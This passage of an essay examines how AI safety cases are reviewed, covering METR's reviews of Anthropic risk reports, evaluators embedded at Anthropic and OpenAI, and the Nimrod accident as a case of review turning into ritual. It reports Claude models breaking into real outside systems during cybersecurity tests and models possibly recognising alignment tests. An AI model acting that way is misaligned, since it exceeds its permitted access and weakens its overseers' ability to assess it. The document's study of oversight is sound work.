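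METR agreed that the risk was low. It graded each objection as minor, significant or critical, and found no critical ones, meaning none that would probably affect the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic addressed many of them, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues. One of the remaining significant issues was that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests more easily than Anthropic believed.

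Anthropic redacted some details of how it trains its models and how they differ from one generation to the next. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged the redactions reasonable, since the details could help competitors. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in general terms some of the evidence it had shared privately. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its review to Anthropic before publication, and Anthropic made no changes to the review.

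### Two weaker arguments in 2026

For its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received an unredacted report and a draft internal review, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several supporting claims weak. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The model may have recognised some tests as tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, so the assessment could have missed other misbehaviour too.

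METR added that it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. This track record is good evidence for estimating the risk, but a company cannot use it to justify a release, since it doesn't exist until afterwards.

METR reviewed both the original report of 11 February and a revision of 3 March, and it recommends reading its review of the original. A revised report is partly the reviewer's work, so the original is a better guide to how well the company assesses risk on its own.

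In May, METR was harsher about a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and the answers allowed too little detail. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

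METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that without other evidence METR would probably have disagreed with it. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. In an updated review, METR considered Anthropic's planned changes and still found the support inadequate. A developer's duty to respond is therefore worth more if the reviewer checks the response.

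Agreement like METR's shouldn't count as approval of a safety case, though readers could easily take METR's as approval of the report. The burden of proof is on the author, so an argument that reaches a true conclusion on inadequate evidence has failed, even if a well-informed reviewer can supply the missing evidence. If the coding-agent company's safety case had the same fault, the outside firm should send it back rather than approve the launch, even if the firm's own tests went well.

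### An incident that the first search missed

In the pilot review, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers. A company's report that it found no concerning incidents is convincing only if it searched well for them.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August "while assembling transcripts to share with METR". They showed a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6.

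Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

METR did not find the fourth incident, and a more careful first search would have found it without METR. But a company that has to hand its records to someone else has a reason to work out which records it has. This one example suggests that a review can be useful before the reviewer has read anything, though it can't show how often preparing for a review uncovers something.

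When METR counted the lack of major incidents in public use in Opus 4.6's favour, an early version of the model had already broken into a real system during testing. METR's statement was still correct, because it was about public use. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until months later, so neither its report nor METR's review could take it into account.

### Low risk on inadequate evidence

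In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions the same.

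Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that such an assessment would detect a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible because Anthropic had several separate reasons for thinking the risk was low. It argued that its models were probably not very capable of acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards.

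The risk is the chance that a model has undetected dangerous aims multiplied by the chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe. To take invented numbers, suppose the evidence about alignment is so weak that the first chance could be as high as 10 per cent, but the model is so limited that the second is only 0.1 per cent. The risk is then at most 1 in 10,000, which one might call low. If a more capable model raises the second chance to 10 per cent and the evidence about alignment stays the same, the risk could be as high as 1 in 100.

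METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and could quickly go out of date. A reader who knew only that METR had agreed would miss this, so reviewers should state the premise their verdict relies on. Anthropic could then treat that premise as a condition, and seek a new review when a model's capabilities passed a stated level.

METR also reported that examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring and would have had no way to tell.

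### What redaction can remove

On 5 November METR published two documents based on much deeper access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time, therefore, it questioned one of Anthropic's judgements as well as the evidence.

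The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

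Anthropic's reason is credible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same. But readers have little means of testing METR's opinion. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

Access to a private version also lets a reviewer check whether the public one gives a fair impression. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions of the August report on research speed. In public, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In private, its central estimate was just below 2, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The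 public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which only someone who had seen both versions could point out.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

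Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October 2026. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compared the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

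OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail.

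| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) | Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months at OpenAI | Six weeks at OpenAI |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed questions about training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
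| Limits on publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI is offering less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he had offered "employee level" access and that the pilot is much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

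The rule about internal models matters most. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but it can't publish anything about that model. Employees at both companies have worried most about unreleased models. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but the public will not learn how the committee responds.

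Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Some check is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken, but this rule gives OpenAI power over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a failed test, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

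Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how the restrictions affected their work, and OpenAI may not redact a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights are valuable because refusing access then has a downside for the company. Readers still don't see the missing evidence, but they can judge how much to discount the conclusions.

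### Whether a guest can be an auditor

METR and the other evaluators are at these companies by invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants in a similar position would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

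The objection about authority is right, and it undermines the comparison with banks. A bank cannot expel its examiners for an awkward finding, and their regulator can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. The objection about closeness is harder to assess. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, and again in October and November, after Gyges wrote. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish those criticisms. Yet in all of these reviews METR also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low. It may have been right each time, but the reviews alone don't show whether it would disagree as readily if that meant losing its access.

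A reviewer can avoid depending on a developer for money more easily than for access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it may not need any one company's support to survive, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's internal models. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A reviewer that might one day sell itself to the company it reviews has a conflict of interest even if it charges nothing.

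Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful about whom they admit. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for accessing public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. Reviewers can reduce this risk by working on the company's own equipment, but the company can then see more of what they do.

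Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Outside auditors would have deep and secure access to confidential information, which they would use to verify companies' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against standards. The paper describes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from audits of limited duration to continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's October review would rank low on this scale because it depended on a document that Anthropic had written. Such a scale would help readers avoid giving a light review the same weight as a deep one.

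Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for auditing in the usual sense. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra accepts that audits and verification by third parties can be useful, but argues that companies should make the evidence itself public, because the field cannot develop standards from private judgements. Brundage and colleagues think publication alone is not enough, because much of the relevant information is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret.

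Each is right about a different kind of evidence. A company can usually publish the design of a staff survey, and outside researchers could have found most of the faults that METR found in Anthropic's. For evidence a company has to keep secret, such as the details of its security, two reviewers who reached their conclusions separately would be better than one, particularly where METR admits that the evidence is open to interpretation.

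### When leaders overrule their own reviewers

No outside evaluator in these arrangements can stop a release. Internal reviewers vary in power. OpenAI's head of safety can veto a training run, but the company's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the employees who comment on a risk report can only advise.

There are reasons to let leaders overrule reviewers. Reviewers can exaggerate, and a reviewer who could block any release would in effect become the decision-maker and face the pressure that comes with that role. They might start to soften their findings because each one could delay a release by months. A reviewer who only advises can be blunter. A leader who makes the final decision also cannot blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

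The FAA's managers overruled their own experts on the 737 MAX at Boeing's request. The people who overrule a safety reviewer are usually those who most want the release. A veto protects against this if its holder has no stake in the launch date and does not fear losing their job.

A company that prefers not to give reviewers a veto could let its leaders delay a release for any reason but require them to explain in writing any decision to go ahead against a reviewer's advice. They would have to send the objection and their reply to the board and the outside reviewers before the launch. If the coding agent's internal reviewer objected that 500 attempts proved very little, the testing firm would then see the objection even if the safety team had removed it from the final document.

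Anthropic has already done part of this by publishing one internal review and giving METR drafts of two. An outside reviewer with the draft can check whether a serious criticism was removed before publication and ask the person who wrote it why. For this to work, internal reviewers would need protection. Anyone with a veto would need it too, because a chief executive who cannot overrule the head of safety may still be able to replace that person.

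## When review becomes a compliance exercise

An organisation can appoint an author, an owner and an independent reviewer and still approve a safety case that nobody has seriously questioned. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) did this with the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), set out what went wrong.

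### The fire and the safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 finished refuelling from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*).

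Fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during the refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a bay containing a very hot air pipe. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve released fuel and the pipe ran hot, both as designed. Engineers had created the danger in stages, fitting the pipe in about 1969, adding an air-conditioning unit that drew on it in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. An inspector looking for worn parts could have passed the aircraft. To find the danger, someone had to work out that fuel could reach the pipe, and a safety case should make people look for combinations like that.

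The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The Review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, attributes the first two phases to the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the third to the MOD's own Nimrod project team, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The third phase included one of the worst mistakes, so the MOD's part in the work matters, even though Haddon-Cave later described the case as entirely outsourced.

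BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire around the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. Haddon-Cave recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ sent someone it had not briefed properly and approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The MOD team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

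The document also contained factual errors about the aircraft. It stated that the bay had a system for detecting and putting out fires, but the bay had none. It stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely had it on throughout a flight. It estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, though the fleet was having about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could probably have corrected all of this, but very few of those at the fleet's base, RAF Kinloss, knew that the safety case existed. The Military Aviation Authority adds that the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

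### Author, challenger, reviewer and owner

The factual errors, the unresolved hazards and the concealment were failures by the people who wrote the safety case. Authors who worked on Nimrods every day would probably have got the facts right, which supports writing safety cases in-house. They might still have misjudged the fire risk, because the MOD's own team shared BAE's belief that the aircraft was safe.

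Nobody had the job of arguing that a Nimrod could catch fire. The RAF already knew from experience that refuelling could push fuel out of a valve, and that fuel running along the fuselage could get back in through joints further aft. A challenger who compared this with a plan of the hot-air pipes would have had a strong case that there was a fire risk. Haddon-Cave found a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions, and he recommended a "questioning culture" where people routinely ask "what if?" and "can you show me?"

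QinetiQ and the MOD could have learned what BAE concealed at the meetings by reading BAE's reports. Even a reader with no engineering knowledge could see from them that four in ten hazards were still open. The MOD was also a poor owner. It had a relatively junior person manage the project, did not check BAE's work and did not properly appoint a safety adviser to audit it.

Reading the reports would have been the easiest way to catch the problem, but it might not have saved the aircraft, because the MOD team eventually considered H73 and got it wrong. A reviewer would have had to find the open hazard and then challenge the answer that closed it.

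### What Haddon-Cave proposed and what the government refused

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly and wanted to reform them. He recommended that each type of aircraft have a single, concise case covering its whole life. The armed services or their regulator would write it in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind authors that their task was to manage risk rather than assume safety.

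The government accepted all but four of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, at least in principle. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* lists the four. The MOD refused to rename the safety case because the term was already widely understood and a change would cause confusion. It also declined to create a single professional body for safety experts, to move the officials who authorise aircraft for service into the regulator, and to rename its "Director General Change" the "Director General Stability".

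The MOD accepted in-house authorship only in principle and said it would still rely on industry for the initial safety case on an aircraft's design. Once the aircraft was in service, the commanders responsible for flying it would own the case. Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own it, but the MOD was probably right, since a regulator that owned a safety case would be reviewing its own document.

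The panel's findings show how hard it is to check a reform of this kind. It marked many recommendations "completed" because a regulation now required what Haddon-Cave had asked for. It said that it had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become shorter or more consistent, and that the involvement of front-line staff was still evolving. An auditor can confirm in an hour that a rule exists, but finding out whether safety cases have improved means reading many of them, old and new, with someone who knows the aircraft.

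### Naming people while asking for a just culture

The Review criticised ten people by name and post, and it also recommended a just culture. Whether the criticism is consistent with a just culture depends on what each person did.

A just culture has never protected concealment, so criticising managers who hid how much work was unfinished is consistent with it. Approving a set of reports unread is also hard to describe as an honest slip. But if QinetiQ's advisers did this regularly, the company deserves scrutiny as well as the individuals under James Reason's substitution test.

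The officers in the MOD's project team are a harder example. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes the pressure on them. Their part of the MOD had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years, while wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on an ageing fleet. The team's leader reported feeling "abandoned" when the MOD removed the layer of supervision above the post. Haddon-Cave concluded that such pressures partly explained the officers' failures but did not excuse them. But if most capable officers in that job would have given the safety case as little attention, naming these officers does little to protect future aircraft.

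Haddon-Cave anticipated part of this objection. He criticised not only the people nearest the paperwork but also the two very senior figures who had presided over the cuts. Sidney Dekker would still ask who had the authority to decide which conduct deserved blame. The Review had no statutory powers, but public criticism in an official report can end a career, much as a disciplinary hearing can. A single lawyer decided whom to name, without a panel of the kind that Dekker recommends.

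Naming individuals therefore fits a just culture when there is good evidence of concealment or recklessness, but fits poorly when the evidence is mainly of overwork. The executive summary instead identifies the same people only by their posts, such as "the Safety Manager" and "the Task Leader", and readers can still learn everything they need about how the safety case failed. A company that did the same when investigating its own failed safety case would probably get franker answers from its staff next time. The MOD said it aspired to the culture Haddon-Cave described, but that "significant organisational and cultural barriers" still prevented it from fully accepting that culture.

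### How a review loses its purpose

The people working on the Nimrod case thought the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is real evidence of safety, but only for the conditions in which the aircraft flew. Those conditions had changed because the RAF was using the fleet more heavily and keeping it in service longer than planned.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about rare accidents than people tend to assume. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of accident. If the risk has been constant, its operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the accident happens less than about once in 100,000 hours. A fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year could still have one such accident about every ten years.

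Once people believe they know the answer, they use the safety case to write it down, and other pressures, such as payment, determine what it looks like. Haddon-Cave found that long safety cases often served to justify an invoice or to give a report what he called a "thud factor". Some were so repetitive in format that secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared them.

Regulation can lengthen documents too. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, report that safety cases for British offshore platforms can exceed 800 pages. The number of safety case regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Because the document has to be self-contained, it must satisfy specialists in everything from diving to corrosion. One schedule of requirements covers lavatories and washbasins. Each item may be reasonable by itself, but a worker who wants to know what could blow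 up the platform is unlikely to search 800 pages to find out. Thompson and Taylor, who are consultants themselves, suggest a shorter version for the workforce and ask whether much of the work only keeps consultants busy.

Customers add a further pressure when all they want is an approved document. *Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019) describes how this happens in railway signalling. A safety case should summarise safety work that engineers are doing anyway. In practice, according to the paper, the customer and the supplier focus on getting an independent assessor to approve the case. Engineers then choose and schedule safety work to suit the document. In the last weeks before a deadline, they chase missing test reports, check references and close old issues. The paper compares this to a final exam that a student is tempted to prepare for lightly.

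Approval then discourages improvement, because any significant change means repeating the assessment. In one of Weits and Stanghellini's examples, engineers had made a minor error in calculating how far away an approaching train might be. Signallers had to work around it for a long time because the people in charge decided not to update the approved system. Weits and Stanghellini say they simplified and exaggerated their examples to make the point. They also say that the people who write these rail safety cases are closely involved in the projects. If so, writing a safety case in-house does not prevent this problem.

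An audit should catch the problem, but auditors often check whether people followed the procedure instead of whether the argument is sound. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Holden thought some auditors might lack the skill, while others might believe they only had to check compliance. An auditor of the coding-agent case could confirm that the 500 attempts took place, that someone recorded them and that the right manager signed the result, without finding out whether the agent had recognised the test.

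Extra layers of checking can make this worse. If three people check a safety case independently and each notices half of its faults, together they will find seven in eight. But if each assumes that the others have read it carefully, and so notices only one fault in twenty, together they will find about one in seven, far fewer than a single careful reader would find.

### Kelly's seven traps

In 2008, a year before the Nimrod Review, the safety engineer Tim Kelly listed seven traps in an article called *Are Safety Cases Working?* Haddon-Cave thought that many people who sold safety cases should have to read it. The table applies the Military Aviation Authority's explanation of each trap to the coding agent.

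| Trap | What it means | How it could happen with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The apologetic safety case | The author starts after the design is final and makes excuses for its weaknesses | "Engineers sometimes switch off the monitor, but only for urgent repairs" |
| The document-centric view | The aim is to produce a document | The safety team's target is to publish by launch day |
| The approximation to the truth | A neat claim hides rough edges | A diagram shows every hazard as controlled, while the hazard log lists twelve as open |
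| The prescriptive safety case | The author fills in a familiar structure | The team reuses the case for an older agent that could not send emails, so nobody considers emails |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens it after approval | An engineer connects a new tool without checking which claims it affects |
| An imbalance of skills | People can write a case, but nobody can criticise it | The only reviewer has never tested an AI agent |
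| The illusion of pictures | An impressive diagram replaces understanding | The board approves a chart with 200 coloured boxes that no member can explain |

The Nimrod safety case had several of these faults, and QinetiQ's approval of it shows the effect of the imbalance of skills. A reviewer who cannot follow the argument can still check that every box is filled in, and may sincerely believe that this is a review.

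### Whether AI companies are heading the same way

Safety cases for AI are only about two years old, so there has been little time to neglect them. But some of the pressures that spoiled older safety cases are already present.

Companies have begun to write safety documents to fit the law, as OpenAI did with its framework for Californian and European rules. This is sensible for compliance, but it can leave risks out. A company that assessed only what California counts as catastrophic might never examine a coding agent that could cause $200 million in losses. California also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. This makes their promises more reliable, but it gives them a reason to promise actions they can easily prove, such as running a named test, rather than results, such as keeping a risk below a stated level.

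Release dates also put pressure on review. METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came too late to inform the release. Developers also update their models far more often than railways replace their signalling. If each significant update requires a new assessment, staff will be tempted to classify significant updates as insignificant.

Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could inadvertently become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what their authors already believe. They link this danger to their complaint that work on AI safety cases pays too little attention to development. They also object to a proposal to turn arguments from safety cases into fixed standards, because it would encourage Kelly's prescriptive trap. They cite a paper by Bowen and colleagues that treats a safety case as something a developer confirms once, after which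 testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues consider this a misreading of British defence standards, but they suspect that the way AI researchers have presented safety cases may have encouraged it.

They warn of a risk rather than an established failure. They accept that researchers in this field do not set out to write confirmatory documents, and that many of the tests are rigorous. The Nimrod safety case's author did not know whether the aircraft had a fire suppression system in the bay, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers knew their eleven tests well and published many of their own doubts.

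The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more fundamental doubt. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. This could happen if an engineer who has to finish an argument that the agent is safe starts to treat awkward results as obstacles to the argument rather than as information about the agent.

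Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That describes a good safety case, but Greenblatt could answer that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were also supposed to write a good one. His objection is strongest when the company has already decided to launch and the document has to reach a certain conclusion, and weaker when the author can report that the risk is too high without having failed at the task.

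Anthropic's risk reports come close to giving authors that freedom, and in this respect resemble Haddon-Cave's "risk case". Some pressure remains, because a company that has released its models has an obvious reason to avoid calling their risk "high".

AI models could speed up the decay if companies use them to write safety cases, though it is unclear how much companies already do this. If a secretary could fill in a format without knowing the aircraft, a language model could fill it in within minutes, and the text would be fluent whether or not anyone had thought about the hazards. A long document would no longer show even that somebody had spent time on it. A model given earlier safety cases as examples would also tend to repeat their structure and their omissions.

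Models may be more useful as critics. The Nimrod case contained statements that anyone could have checked against the aircraft's drawings and maintenance records. A model could check every factual claim in a safety case against the company's records before a human reviewer began. Anthropic has already had a model criticise a draft risk report. If a company's engineers wrote the argument and its models checked it, the engineers would still have to work out why the system is safe, which is the benefit Habli and colleagues fear losing.

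### What a legal duty can achieve

These problems are not a reason for governments to stop requiring safety cases, since many organisations would not do the analysis without a legal duty. Thompson and Taylor criticise Britain's offshore regime but do not want the country to abandon it. They say it is widely accepted that writing a safety case while designing a platform reduces the risk of a major accident, although they offer no data.

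A warning that nobody has to answer can be dismissed, as the Nimrod's history shows. In 1998 an RAF review team reported that the fleet was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft, and called for close attention to the threat to safety standards. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the report was dismissed in the notes of a meeting about it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In Haddon-Cave's view, managers did not sufficiently heed the warning in the years before the accident. Officials would have found the report harder to dismiss if the law had required the MOD to reply in writing and explain what it would change.

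The effect of the duty therefore depends on what it requires. A company that must submit a document will submit one, but a company that must show an inspector how it resolved each serious hazard has to do at least some of the work of resolving them. A company that must hand over its records has to find them first, as Anthropic did when it discovered a fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. The law could also require less paper. Thompson and Taylor propose that offshore regulators let a safety case refer to a database that inspectors can search, so that the document itself contains only the argument and the main hazards.

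A law cannot make reviewers curious, but it can give curious reviewers the time, access and authority to pursue a question, and it can require the company to reply.

### Telling a live review from a ritual

An outsider usually sees only the finished safety case, which can look good even if the review was a formality. The changes that came from the review are better evidence of whether it was genuine. Reviewers might have made the author narrow a claim, or made the company postpone a release, reduce an agent's access or rerun a test. For the coding agent, the first draft might have claimed that the agent was safe with an engineer's full access, and the final version only that it was safe without access to live systems. If the company kept its drafts, a board member could check for such changes in an afternoon.

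A long run of approvals without changes is suspicious, even though a single one may only mean that the case was good. If a competent reviewer would find a serious fault in one safety case in four, the chance of finding none in ten cases in a row is less than 6 per cent. A company with such a record should first check whether its reviewers are reading the cases, although its authors may be exceptional.

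A company can test its reviewers by planting errors. Before sending out a draft, someone could insert ten false statements, such as a safeguard that the system does not have, and keep a sealed list of them. The more of these the reviewers find, the stronger the evidence that their approval means the draft is sound. Reviewers who find only two have probably missed most of the real errors as well. The company must remove every planted error before anyone relies on the document, and it should warn reviewers that it sometimes does this, or they will reasonably feel tricked.

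Two reviewers who work separately can also provide an estimate of how many faults remain, without planted errors. Suppose the first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the faults that the first one found. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the two have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things. If the two lists hardly overlap, many faults probably remain.

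An outsider can also look at the hazards that were open at the start of a review and ask how many the company closed with new evidence or a change to the system, and how many it closed by changing the label. The MOD, for example, closed H73 by calling it tolerable. The closing dates are useful too. If a company closed 40 hazards in the week before launch, it probably closed most of them to meet the deadline.

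An inspector can also learn from the people who work with the system. The inspector could ask each of five engineers who use the coding agent what it must never have access to, and what they would do if they saw it get around a check. The engineers need not have read the safety case, but they should know the limits it depends on. At RAF Kinloss, this test would have exposed the problem in a few minutes, before anyone opened the safety case.

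A company that knows which signs its board looks for can fake some of them. If the board counts how many claims were narrowed during review, authors can start with a claim that is far too broad and narrow it when reviewers object. Delays are harder to fake because they cost money and annoy the people who wanted the launch. A board that wants to know whether its reviewers have any influence could ask which release they last delayed, for how long, and what the company fixed in the meantime.
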